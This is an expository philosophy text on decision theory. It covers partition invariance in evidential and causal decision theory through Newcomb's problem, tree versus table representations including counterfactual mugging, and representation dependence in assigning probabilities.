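Many readers of the puzzle in *Scientific American* noticed this assumption. Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Of these readers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Many of the one-boxers calculated that taking one box is better if the predictor is right with probability at least 0.5005. Many readers also objected that dominance reasoning requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, which the states in the prediction partition are not.

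Nozick had already formulated that rule in his original paper and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces a tendency toward scholarly behavior. T had neither the disease nor the gene. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father is. He concludes that whether dominance reasoning applies depends on whether the act influences the state, not on whether the two are probabilistically dependent.

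Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, add that people are normally right to treat such dependence as a sign of influence, and that it becomes irrelevant only when they know there is none. Nozick was careful about how much the example proves. He thought that anyone who uses an easy case to settle a hard one must also explain why the hard one seems harder, without appealing to anything that might justify a different answer in the hard case.

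The choice of columns needs some restriction, because rearranging them can make one option dominate another. The earlier option o1 is worth 8 in S1 and 2 in S2, while o2 is worth 1 in S1 and 7 in S2. Let T1 be the state in which the agent takes o1 and S1 holds, or takes o2 and S2 holds, and let T2 cover the remaining possibilities. Then o1 is worth 8 in T1 and 2 in T2, while o2 is worth 7 in T1 and 1 in T2, so o1 dominates. Yet if S2 has a probability of 0.9 whatever the agent does, o2 has an expected utility of 6.4 and o1 only 2.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that dominance settles a problem if it applies to any accurate representation of it. This rule is reliable only if tables like the one with T1 and T2 do not count as accurate.

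The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes EDT and CDT as disagreeing about which tables are adequate. Both theories can use the unconditional formula. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, so it allows the accuracy partition. CDT requires states that are causally independent of the acts, so it allows the prediction partition.

### Jeffrey's formula

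EDT can also drop the requirement altogether. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by letting the probability of a state vary with the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S).

Here V(A & S) is the value of doing A in state S. Under the prediction partition, this calculation gave EDT's values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The accuracy partition gives the same values because the calculation adds the same products in a different order.

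The result holds for every partition. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines the desirability of an act as E(u | A), the expectation of utility given that the agent does A, and this definition does not mention states at all. Let each w be a complete way the world could be, with utility u(w). Then

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · u(w), summing over all worlds w.

Now divide the worlds into states S₁, …, Sₙ. The value of A in a state is the average over the worlds in that state,

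V(A & Sᵢ) = Σ P(w | A & Sᵢ) · u(w), summing over the worlds in Sᵢ.

Jeffrey's formula multiplies this average by P(Sᵢ | A). For any world w in Sᵢ, P(Sᵢ | A) · P(w | A & Sᵢ) = P(w | A), so state Sᵢ contributes the sum of P(w | A) · u(w) over its worlds. Each world belongs to exactly one state, so adding up the states' contributions gives V(A). This is the law of total expectation, which lets one compute an average by first averaging within groups.

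Even a partition unrelated to the problem gives the same answer. If the columns are "rain in Lima tomorrow" and "no rain in Lima tomorrow", one-boxing has a value of $990,000 in both. One can also use the outcomes themselves as the states, which the textbook calls the state-free method. But each entry has to be an average over everything its column contains, so merging two columns and keeping the entry from only one of them will give a different answer.

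So EDT is partition invariant. This doesn't show that its recommendations are good, because a theory can give the same wrong recommendation under every partition. If the gene is bad enough and the evidence strong enough, Jeffrey's formula gives playing baseball the higher expected utility for Nozick's undecided scholar under every partition.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses and Skyrms's K-partitions

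Causal decision theorists cannot accept P(S | A) as the weight, because an act can be evidence for a state without influencing it. One alternative is to keep the unconditional formula and restrict the partitions. David Lewis recognized that the formula fails badly without a restriction. Suppose a patient cares only about surviving, and a drug would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 90%. If the states are "she survives" and "she dies", with values 1 and 0, then taking the drug and refusing it both score P(she survives), so the drug appears worthless. In general, if everything within a state has the same utility, the formula gives every act the same score.

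Lewis therefore allows only partitions whose cells are dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis specifies, as fully as possible, how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. His formula is U(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K & A), where the K's are the dependency hypotheses.

The student who thinks studying is pointless shows how this works. In the textbook's version, she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 with studying and 5 without it, and failing is worth −8 with studying and −2 without it. If the columns are "pass" and "fail", not studying dominates. Assume that studying never causes anyone to fail and that her choice is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. The dependency hypotheses then give this table:

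| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |

Studying then comes out ahead, with the same figures that Jeffrey's formula gives. In Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box holds the million" is a dependency hypothesis, because it determines what each act would bring. "The prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because an agent who takes one box when the prediction is right would have made it wrong by taking both. Lewis's restriction therefore excludes the accuracy partition, and two-boxing wins by $1,000.

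Brian Skyrms's version divides the facts into those outside the agent's influence (K) and those the agent may influence (C):

U(A) = Σ P(K) · Σ P(C | K & A) · U(C & K & A).

The inner sum has the form of Jeffrey's formula, applied within one K at a time, and the outer sum averages the results using probabilities that ignore the act. Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) assigns numbers to the smoking lesion problem, with a gene in place of the lesion. Enjoying a cigarette has a utility of 2 and cancer has a utility of −1,000. With Armendt's illustrative probabilities, Jeffrey's formula gives about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining. In Skyrms's formula, the inner sum is about −843 for smoking and −845 for refraining if the agent has the gene, and about −153 and −155 if the agent does not. Smoking is better by about 2 in either case, so it has the higher average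 whatever the probability of the gene.

An agent who is unsure what causes what can include the rival causal hypotheses among the K's. In Newcomb's problem, suppose she gives probability q to her choice influencing the contents of the box, with the usual 99% reliability. If it does, one-boxing is better by $979,000, and if it doesn't, two-boxing is better by $1,000. If q itself does not depend on her choice, one-boxing is better overall whenever q is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no influence, but they think someone who cannot rule out influence has reason to take one.

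### Causal formulas that work for any partition

The other way to repair CDT is to change the formula so that every partition gives the same answer. For example, an agent might think that she is 80% likely to one-box and that the predictor is 99% reliable whichever choice she makes. The table shows two ways of supposing that she one-boxes.

| Possibility | Her probability | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
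|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.792 | 0.99 | 0.794 |
| Takes one box, million absent | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.206 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, million absent | 0.198 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning, which Jeffrey uses, discards the possibilities in which she takes both boxes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the nearest one in which she one-boxes. The boxes are already full or empty, so their contents are the same in the nearest possibility. The 0.002 therefore moves to the first row and the 0.198 to the second.

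James Joyce's causal formula uses imaged probabilities throughout. If Pᴬ is the probability function after imaging on A, then U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) · U(A & S), where U(A & S) is the average of u(w) within S, weighted by Pᴬ. The proof of invariance is the same as for Jeffrey's formula, with Pᴬ(w) in place of P(w | A).

This changes the weights in the accuracy partition. If she took one box, the prediction would be right with probability 0.794, so one-boxing is worth $794,000. If she took both, it would be right with probability 0.206, so two-boxing is worth 0.206 × $1,000 + 0.794 × $1,001,000 = $795,000. The prediction partition also gives $794,000 and $795,000. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's earlier proposal, which uses the probability of "if I took both boxes, the prediction would be right", gives the same result. But it requires such conditionals to be definitely true or false, which is doubtful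 for "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads".

Jordan Howard Sobel starts from a similar calculation over complete worlds and proves that U(A) = Σ P(S) · U(A given S) for any partition. The weights are unconditional, and the entries change instead. One can read "U(A given S)" as the causal expected utility of A after the agent updates her beliefs on S. If our agent learns only that the prediction is right, she becomes 80% confident the million is there, because she was 80% confident she would one-box. If she learns only that it is wrong, her confidence in the million falls to 20%.

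| | Prediction right (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $800,000 | $200,000 | $794,000 |
| Take both boxes | $801,000 | $201,000 | $795,000 |

Two-boxing now dominates under the accuracy partition as well. *Analyses Of Expected Utilities in A Causal Decision Theory* (Sobel 1991) also proves a theorem that uses the utility of an act and a state together, as an ordinary decision table does, but this theorem holds only for certain partitions. Sobel considers the restricted theorem more useful in applications such as Newcomb's problem and the unrestricted one more important for theory. That seems fair, since nobody would naturally write $801,000 in a cell where two-boxing yields $1,000.

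### Whether causal judgments come in too early

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that an agent can't use Skyrms's formula until she has found a suitable partition. To find one, she must already know which facts are outside her influence and which are causally relevant to the outcome. Eells thought this was too much for a useful decision theory to require. EDT has an advantage here, because an agent can form conditional probabilities from how often things occur together, without any view about causes.

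Armendt replies that the agent's preferences can identify the right partition. In the right partition, the value she assigns to an act on the hypothesis that a state K holds doesn't change when we add the hypothesis that she does the act. Partitioning by what was predicted passes this test for the agent above. On the hypothesis that the million is there, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000, whether or not we add that she takes both boxes. Partitioning by whether the prediction is right fails. On the hypothesis that it is right, two-boxing is worth $801,000, but adding that she takes both boxes reduces this to $1,000, since the million can't then be there.

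This answers the complaint that there is no general way to find the partition. It still requires causal judgment, because the agent arrives at $801,000 only by holding the contents of the box fixed while she considers a different choice. Armendt accepts that a partition is correct relative to the agent's beliefs, including her causal ones, and thinks that the pattern in her preferences often results from those beliefs.

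The invariant formulas also require causal judgment. They no longer need what *Confession of a causal decision theorist* calls a "privileged partition", but they do need Pᴬ. One can define Pᴬ(E) as Σ P(K) · P(E | K & A), where K ranges over a partition of dependency hypotheses, so the causal information that used to determine the columns now determines the probabilities. A causal graph could also supply this information. The invariant formulas are still an improvement, because redrawing the columns no longer changes the choice. But two encodings are equivalent for CDT only if they agree on Pᴬ as well as P.

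The strength of this objection depends on whether it is reasonable to require agents to have causal beliefs. Every version of expected utility theory takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given, and CDT adds her beliefs about what her acts influence. People are often more confident in such beliefs than in any exact probability. Nozick's undecided scholar, for example, needs no theory of causation to know that his decision can't affect who his father is. The objection is stronger against anyone who hoped to explain rational choice without mentioning causes.

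Jeffrey tried to keep causal notions out of the theory by denying that Newcomb problems are real decisions. In an ordinary decision, he argues, the probabilities of the acts change during deliberation while the probability of each state given each act stays fixed. Newcomb problems, as he presents them, also fix the probability of each act given each state. The agent above has a 0.997 probability of one-boxing given that the million is there. Together with the predictor's 99% reliability, this implies that she is 80% likely to one-box, which leaves her nothing to decide. But the usual statement of the puzzle gives only the predictor's reliability, so his objection seems to apply only to a more detailed version. Despite his objection, Jeffrey says he likes Skyrms's theory best among the causal theories.

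Joyce, a causal decision theorist, defends Jeffrey's framework in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2000). He holds that every reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant, and that no one can adequately formulate CDT without using Jeffrey's theory as the basic account of rational desire. The formulas above make this plausible. Lewis and Skyrms need a value for each act together with each K, and when a K leaves the outcome open, that value is an average of the kind Jeffrey defined. Joyce's own formula is Jeffrey's with a different probability function. But a causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, because Jeffrey's way of averaging over worlds doesn't determine whether the weights should come from conditioning or imaging.

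## The same problem written as a tree and as a table

Whoever writes a decision table has to choose what each row stands for. If the agent acts only once, each row is an act. If the agent acts, learns something and then acts again, each row can be a complete plan that settles every later choice in advance. A tree can represent the same problem, with the agent making each choice when it comes up. Game theorists call the table of plans the normal form and the tree the extensive form.

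*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of a walker in the Lake District who must decide whether to buy a newspaper for its weather forecast, and later whether to take a waterproof. Buying the newspaper lowers her utility by one unit. Suppose that rain has a probability of one half and that the forecast is always right. If she doesn't buy the newspaper, her utility with the waterproof is 10 in rain and 14 in dry weather, and her utility without it is 0 in rain and 20 in dry weather.

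The usual way to solve a tree is backward induction, which starts with the last choices. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof gives 9 and leaving it gives −1, so she would take it. After a dry forecast, she would leave it and get 19 instead of 13. Buying the newspaper is therefore worth (9 + 19)/2 = 14. Her best option without it is to take the waterproof, which is worth 12, so she buys the newspaper. The table gives the same answer:

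| Plan | Rain | Dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newspaper, take waterproof | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| No newspaper, leave it | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Newspaper, take it only if the forecast is rain | 9 | 19 | 14 |
| Newspaper, always take it | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Newspaper, never take it | −1 | 19 | 9 |
| Newspaper, take it only if the forecast is dry | −1 | 13 | 6 |

Once she has bought the newspaper, the value of a plan is the sum over the possible forecasts of P(forecast) × the value of what the plan does after that forecast. Each term depends only on the choice in its own branch, so making the best choice in every branch gives the best total. This reasoning requires that she rank plans by expected utility and that nothing in one branch depend on what she would do in another.

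### Four ways to redraw a tree

Many different trees can have the same table. F. B. Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952) describes four simple transformations that can turn any game tree into any equivalent one. Two trees are equivalent if they have the same reduced normal form, which is the table that remains after merging strategies that always lead to the same outcomes.

Coalescing merges consecutive moves by the same player. Suppose a diner can take scones or pass, and if she passes, she chooses between cake and ice cream. The coalesced tree has a single choice among scones, cake and ice cream. In the original tree, "scones, but cake if I pass" and "scones, but ice cream if I pass" are separate plans, but both end in scones. Merging these two plans in the table leaves the same three rows as the coalesced tree produces.

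Adding a superfluous move inserts a choice that affects nothing. The diner might have to press one of two buttons, neither connected to anything, before eating her cake. Plans that differ only in the button have identical rows, so the reduced table doesn't change.

Interchange reverses the order of two moves when neither player observes the other's. Suppose Bob hides a coin in one hand and Ann guesses which hand. One tree starts with Bob's move and puts Ann's two nodes in an information set, a group of nodes that the player can't tell apart. The other starts with Ann writing down her guess, which Bob doesn't see before he hides the coin. Ann wins in the same cases in both trees.

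Inflation-deflation changes what a player remembers about her own moves. Suppose a driver parks in the north or south lot in the morning and walks to one of the lots in the evening. If she remembers where she parked, she has eight plans, because each must specify where to park and where to walk after each choice. These plans produce only four distinct outcomes, since her instruction for the lot she didn't use never matters. If she forgets, she has four plans, which produce the same four outcomes, so the reduced tables match. But a forgetful driver who decides afresh in the evening could easily walk to the wrong lot.

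This last case suggests that the table leaves something out. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that inflation-deflation changes a game's strategic features. They show that it is unnecessary if no player forgets anything, because two of the other transformations and a modified version of the third are then enough to convert any finite game to its reduced normal form.

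### Invariance as a condition on solutions

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which of these equilibria are self-enforcing. They listed backward induction, the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and invariance as conditions that seemed necessary. Invariance requires the solution to depend only on the reduced normal form.

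Subgame perfection, a standard solution concept, violates representation invariance. Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium subgame perfect if it is also an equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. In the following game, Ann can stay out, or enter and go up or down. If she enters, Bob chooses left or right without seeing which way she went. Ann's payoff is listed first.

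| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann enters, up | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann enters, down | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |

If Ann's moves are coalesced, she chooses among all three options at once. "Ann stays out, Bob would go right" is then an equilibrium, because entering would give her at most 0. It is also subgame perfect, since no smaller part of the tree forms a game of its own. Splitting her choice, so that she first decides whether to enter and then whether to go up or down, leaves the reduced table unchanged. But the part after she enters is now a game of its own, in which up is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob therefore goes left, Ann gets 3 by entering, and the equilibrium in which she stays out is no longer subgame perfect.

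In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, the economist Peter Hammond states the corresponding requirement for behavior, that equivalent normal forms should lead to the same chosen consequences. He traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. Perea, in *Transformations of Games*, calls invariance desirable if one believes that the transformation preserves the strategic features. Elmes and Reny deny that transformations involving forgetting do this.

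### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a problem in which even an agent who maximizes expected utility makes opposite choices depending on whether she uses the tree or the table. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. Omega is honest and will never return. The agent learns of the game only when Omega tells her the coin landed tails.

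| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the table, paying is the better choice. At the tree's node after tails, however, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so refusing is better there. The walker's tree and table agreed because each branch's value depended only on the choice made in that branch. Here the choice on tails also determines the payoff on heads. Huntley and Troffaes exclude such cases by assuming that the probabilities of states don't depend on the decision, so their theorems about trees and tables don't cover Omega's game.

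According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT refuse. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, and to someone who already knows it landed tails, paying is evidence only of being $100 poorer. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, pays. An updateless procedure chooses a whole policy by its average value from a standpoint before any observations, then does what the policy prescribes for whatever it observes. (Some versions evaluate policies by searching for proofs about the agent's own program.)

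In one simpler problem, a stranger asks for $100 without any coin toss, and nearly everyone would refuse. In another, the agent must give Omega a binding answer before the toss, and an agent who maximizes expected dollars would agree to pay. Omega's original game has the same table as the binding version, but its final node offers the same payoffs as the stranger's request. A procedure that gives the usual answers to the simpler problems must therefore either pay Omega, treating the same final choice differently because it belongs to a larger tree, or refuse, treating two trees with the same table differently.

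An agent who decides afresh at each node would still like a way to commit herself to paying. Nesov notes that if she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. On tails she would then prefer losing $100 to losing $1,000, and signing would be worth $4,950 on average. In the actual problem she has no chance to sign one. A commenter on the post argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays must pay when asked. Another answers that the coin has already landed and nothing she does now will bring the $10,000.

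A symmetric version removes the bad luck. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one who always refuses gets nothing. EDT could recommend paying here for ordinary reasons, because if the agent knows that she would act alike on both sides, paying is evidence that she will get the $10,000. This version may therefore not be the stronger case for policies that it appears to be.

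The starting point from which an updateless agent chooses its policy also needs justification. One commenter imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and play Omega's game otherwise, the policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent that started from those probabilities doesn't revise this calculation when it meets Omega, but one whose starting point already includes the fact that the coin landed tails refuses to pay. An updateless agent's choice may therefore stay the same when the tree is redrawn but reverse when the starting point moves.

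### Hammond's argument for equivalence

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers a single agent who faces chance but no predictor. He assumes that the consequences she chooses depend only on which consequences the tree makes available, however the tree arranges them. He also assumes that she behaves the same way in a subtree as she would if it were the whole problem. If both assumptions hold in every finite tree whose chance branches all have positive probability, her preferences must be complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that what she gets otherwise is the same in both cases. With a continuity condition added, she must maximize expected utility.

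For example, an agent who violates independence in a familiar way might prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In one tree, she has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the first two options, and otherwise gets nothing. Planning to take the certain money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.8). If only the available consequences matter, she should gamble when she reaches the choice. Consistency in subtrees requires her to take the $3,000 there. She can't do both, so Hammond's assumptions exclude her preferences.

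Some everyday mistakes make the assumptions attractive. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small until he treats the purchase as two separate ones and realizes that, if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. However, in his paper on normal form games, Hammond writes that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality", but show that its critics should explain how to choose in sequence.

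### Which premise to reject

The agent who violates independence could plan to gamble and stick to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of "resolute" choice. A resolute chooser treats the tree and the table as equivalent but gives up consistency in subtrees, as an updateless agent does in Omega's game. She denies that choosing between $3,000 and the gamble after surviving a 75% risk of getting nothing is the same as facing that choice on its own.

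The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld rejects the other premise. If she knows that she will take the $3,000 when she reaches the node, she can't make herself gamble there by planning to now. The table lists that plan as a row, but it isn't available to her in the tree. More generally, someone at the start of a tree controls only the present move, and someone at a later node has new information and can no longer alter the branches that didn't occur. This objection seems right for people who will abandon their plans, but it is weaker against an agent that can carry out a plan it would not choose afresh.

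Seidenfeld does not use this point to defend violations of independence. As the *Editors' Note* to a 1988 exchange on his work explains, he would rather give up ordering, the axiom that requires complete preferences, because dropping independence leads to incoherence in sequences of choices. Rabinowicz (1995) describes the underlying result that an agent who violates independence and plans around her own predicted choices must violate "dynamic substitution", the principle that a plan stays acceptable when one replaces an option at a later node with an equally good one. Suppose our agent, on reaching the node, would be indifferent between the gamble and $2,800 for certain. From the start, the gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000. Replacing it with the $2,800 gives her a 25% chance of $2,800, which she likes less than even a 25% chance of $3,000. The replacement makes no difference to her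 at the node but makes the plan worse at the start.

Whether that is incoherent is disputable, since she values the two options equally only after the risk has passed. Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) identifies such choices between equally good branches as the crux of Seidenfeld's argument. Steele also criticizes Hammond's argument and replaces it with a related one in the style of a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

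Huntley and Troffaes prove that choosing from the table agrees with choosing in every subtree only if the agent has a complete and transitive ranking and satisfies a form of independence, so an agent who gives up ordering also loses this agreement. Suppose an agent rules out only dominated options. Between (0, 10) and (4, 4), where the numbers are payoffs in two states, she finds both acceptable. If she could earlier have taken (5, 5), then when choosing from the table she rules out (4, 4), which (5, 5) dominates, but not (0, 10). Her view of the later choice then depends on an option that is no longer available. Backward induction still finds the acceptable plans for her, so a procedure can work through a tree from the end without treating each subtree as if it stood alone.

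One could try to save both of Hammond's premises by including the untaken branches in the outcomes. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses a person who cares whether Barbara would have started shouting in a situation that never arose. Such a person can still be a consequentialist if what Barbara would have done counts as part of the consequence. Similarly, an agent could describe paying Omega as "losing $100 under a policy that would have won $10,000 on heads". Paying the stranger who asks for $100 then has different consequences from paying Omega, so consistency in subtrees no longer requires the same answer to both. But as with Maurice's holidays, the redescription helps only if the added difference gives the agent a reason to care. People who pay and people who refuse disagree about whether a prize she can no longer win gives her such a reason.

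## Assigning probabilities without evidence

Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value under every partition, but the agent needs probabilities before she can use it. If her method for assigning them depends on her vocabulary, her choices will too. Suppose she knows nothing about a hidden object, and someone offers her a $60 ticket that pays $100 if the object is colorful. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, describe two vocabularies she might use. If her language has only the word "colorful", there are two possibilities, and treating them alike gives "colorful" a probability of 1/2. If it instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", with "colorful" meaning that at least one of them applies, there are eight combinations of true and false. Seven of them make the object colorful, so treating all eight alike gives a probability of 7/8. The ticket's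 expected payout is $50 with the first vocabulary, which is below its price, and $87.50 with the second, which is above it.

The ticket is worth $50 to her if the probability is 1/2 and $87.50 if it is 7/8, so she refuses it in one language and buys it in the other. If the three colors are mutually exclusive, only four possibilities remain, so "colorful" has a probability of 3/4 and she still buys the ticket.

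### Maximum entropy

The agent above follows the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle of maximum entropy extends this to agents who know something about the possibilities. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities, and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and eight have 3 bits. Under this principle, the agent chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows, so that she assumes as little as possible beyond that knowledge.

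Suppose she learns that half of all birds fly. The words "bird" and "fly" give four combinations, and assigning each a probability of 1/4 fits the information, so an unknown thing is a bird with probability 1/2. Halpern and Koller compare this with a language that has the words "bird" and "flying bird". Every flying bird is a bird, so there are only three possibilities: a flying bird, another bird, or something else. Assigning each a probability of 1/3 also fits the information, but makes the thing a bird with probability 2/3. The first language divides the non-birds into those that fly and those that don't, which gives them more weight. A $60 ticket that pays $100 for a bird would again be a bad purchase in the first language and a good one in the second.

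Maximum entropy does pass a weaker test that the logician Jeff Paris calls language invariance, under which adding unrelated words to the agent's language must not change her probabilities. If she adds "heavy" to a language with only "colorful", two of the four combinations are colorful, so the probability of "colorful" is still 1/2. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) discusses a rival that fails this test, the center-of-mass method, which averages all the distributions that fit the information. If the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9, this method gives 0.75. But if her language also has a word for whether the coin is a quarter, the answer falls to about 0.73, although she has learned nothing new.

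Jaeger still finds the center-of-mass answer more intuitive than the maximum entropy answer, which is 0.6 because that is the permitted value closest to one half. The range probably came from somebody tossing the coin and allowing for error, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle of the range. As with a doctor's choice between "survival" and "deaths", the form of the information is evidence about its source. This helps an agent who can guess how someone got the information, but the ticket buyer has no information to interpret.

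### What full independence would require

Halpern and Koller define a change of language as a mapping between two sets of states, X and Y. The mapping f translates every event in X into an event in Y and preserves "or" and "not":

f(S ∪ T) = f(S) ∪ f(T) and f(not S) = not f(S).

A translation f is a faithful embedding if, for any sets of possibilities S and T, S ⊆ T exactly when f(S) ⊆ f(T), so it neither adds nor removes logical connections. Translating "colorful" as {red, blue, green} and "colorless" as {colorless} is faithful. Translating two unrelated statements p and q as the same statement r is not, because the agent would then conclude that p and q always have the same truth value.

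An inference procedure takes constraints on probabilities and selects some of the distributions that satisfy them. Its conclusions are the statements that hold in all the selected distributions. The procedure is representation independent if translating both the constraints and a statement by any faithful embedding never changes whether the statement is a conclusion.

Representation independence is a very strong requirement. Halpern and Koller prove that if an agent knows only that some event T is certain, a representation-independent procedure assigns probability 1 to events that follow from T and 0 to events that T rules out. For any other event, it can conclude at most that the probability is neither 0 nor 1.

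A version of their argument with mutually exclusive colors shows why. Suppose that, without any information, the procedure gives "colorful" the probability α. One faithful embedding translates "colorful" as "red", so "red" also has probability α, and similar embeddings give α to "blue", "green" and "colorless". Exactly one of these four possibilities holds, so 4α = 1 and α = 1/4. But the original translation also gives {red, blue, green} the probability α, while the probabilities of the three colors add up to 3α, so no value of α satisfies both conditions. Paris had already proved a similar result for procedures that always select a single distribution.

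The ticket's expected profit could then be anything between a loss of $60 and a gain of $40, so the agent needs another rule to decide. If she goes by the worst case, she will refuse a one-cent ticket that pays $100 if the object is colorful. She will also refuse one that pays $100 if it isn't, even though buying both would cost two cents and return $100 for certain.

Some representation-independent procedures draw extra conclusions from probabilistic information. Halpern and Koller construct one that, when told only that an event has a probability of at least 1/4, concludes that the probability is at least 1/3, and otherwise adds nothing. It satisfies the definition of representation independence, but there is no good reason to use it.

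### Assuming independence

Agents also need to ignore irrelevant information. If at least 90% of birds fly and a particular bird is red, most people would still expect it to fly, but logic alone allows that no red bird does. Maximum entropy deals with many such cases by treating subjects as independent unless the information connects them. Halpern and Koller prove that no representation-independent procedure can treat two subjects as independent by default, even when the agent has no information about one of them.

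One coin and one object are enough to produce the conflict. The agent knows that the coin is fair and knows nothing about the object's color. Let r be the probability that the object is red. If she assumes that heads and red are independent, "heads and red" has probability r/2.

She could describe the same four combinations with "heads" and "match", where "match" means heads with a red object or tails with an object of another color. Because heads and red are independent, "match" has a probability of r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2, whatever r is. If the procedure is representation independent, it must also treat heads and match as independent, so "heads and match" has a probability of 1/4. But this is the same event as "heads and red", so r/2 = 1/4 and r = 1/2. The same reasoning gives blue and green a probability of 1/2 each, which is impossible if the three colors exclude one another.

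"Match" is an odd word because it combines a coin with a color. One could therefore keep the assumption of independence and deny that switching from "red" to "match" merely changes the language. Halpern and Koller take this approach.

### Invariance under some changes of language

Halpern and Koller's compromise begins with a choice of a set of prior distributions for each language. If the agent learns that an event is certain, she conditions each prior on it. If she learns a fact about probabilities, she moves each prior to the closest distribution that fits the fact, as measured by relative entropy. They prove that this procedure is invariant under a faithful embedding exactly when each prior in one language has a counterpart in the other that gives translated events the same probabilities.

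Maximum entropy is the special case in which every language starts with equal probabilities. It is therefore invariant when a re-encoding splits every state into the same number of new ones, but not when it splits "colorful" into three and leaves "colorless" whole. A designer could make the agent refuse the ticket in both languages by giving red, blue and green a prior probability of 1/6 each and "colorless" 1/2. But the designer has to decide that "colorful" and "colorless" should start out equally likely, since starting with equal probabilities for the four possibilities would give "colorful" a probability of 3/4 in both languages.

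A procedure can keep independence as a default by using as priors all the distributions that treat separate subjects, such as colors and birds, as independent. It is invariant under translations that stay within a subject, such as "colorful" into "red, blue or green", but needn't be invariant under a translation of "red" into "sparrow" or under the switch to "match". These priors don't give "colorful" a definite probability.

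Jaeger's construction keeps full representation independence but gives up precision. It finds the coarsest partition that can express what the agent knows, applies maximum entropy to the cells, and leaves the probabilities within each cell open. For example, an agent might know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9. Ordinary maximum entropy gives life a probability of 0.5 if the agent's language has the word "life", but 0.75 if it has "plant life" and "animal life" instead. Jaeger's version gives 0.5 in both cases, because the agent's information only distinguishes life from no life.

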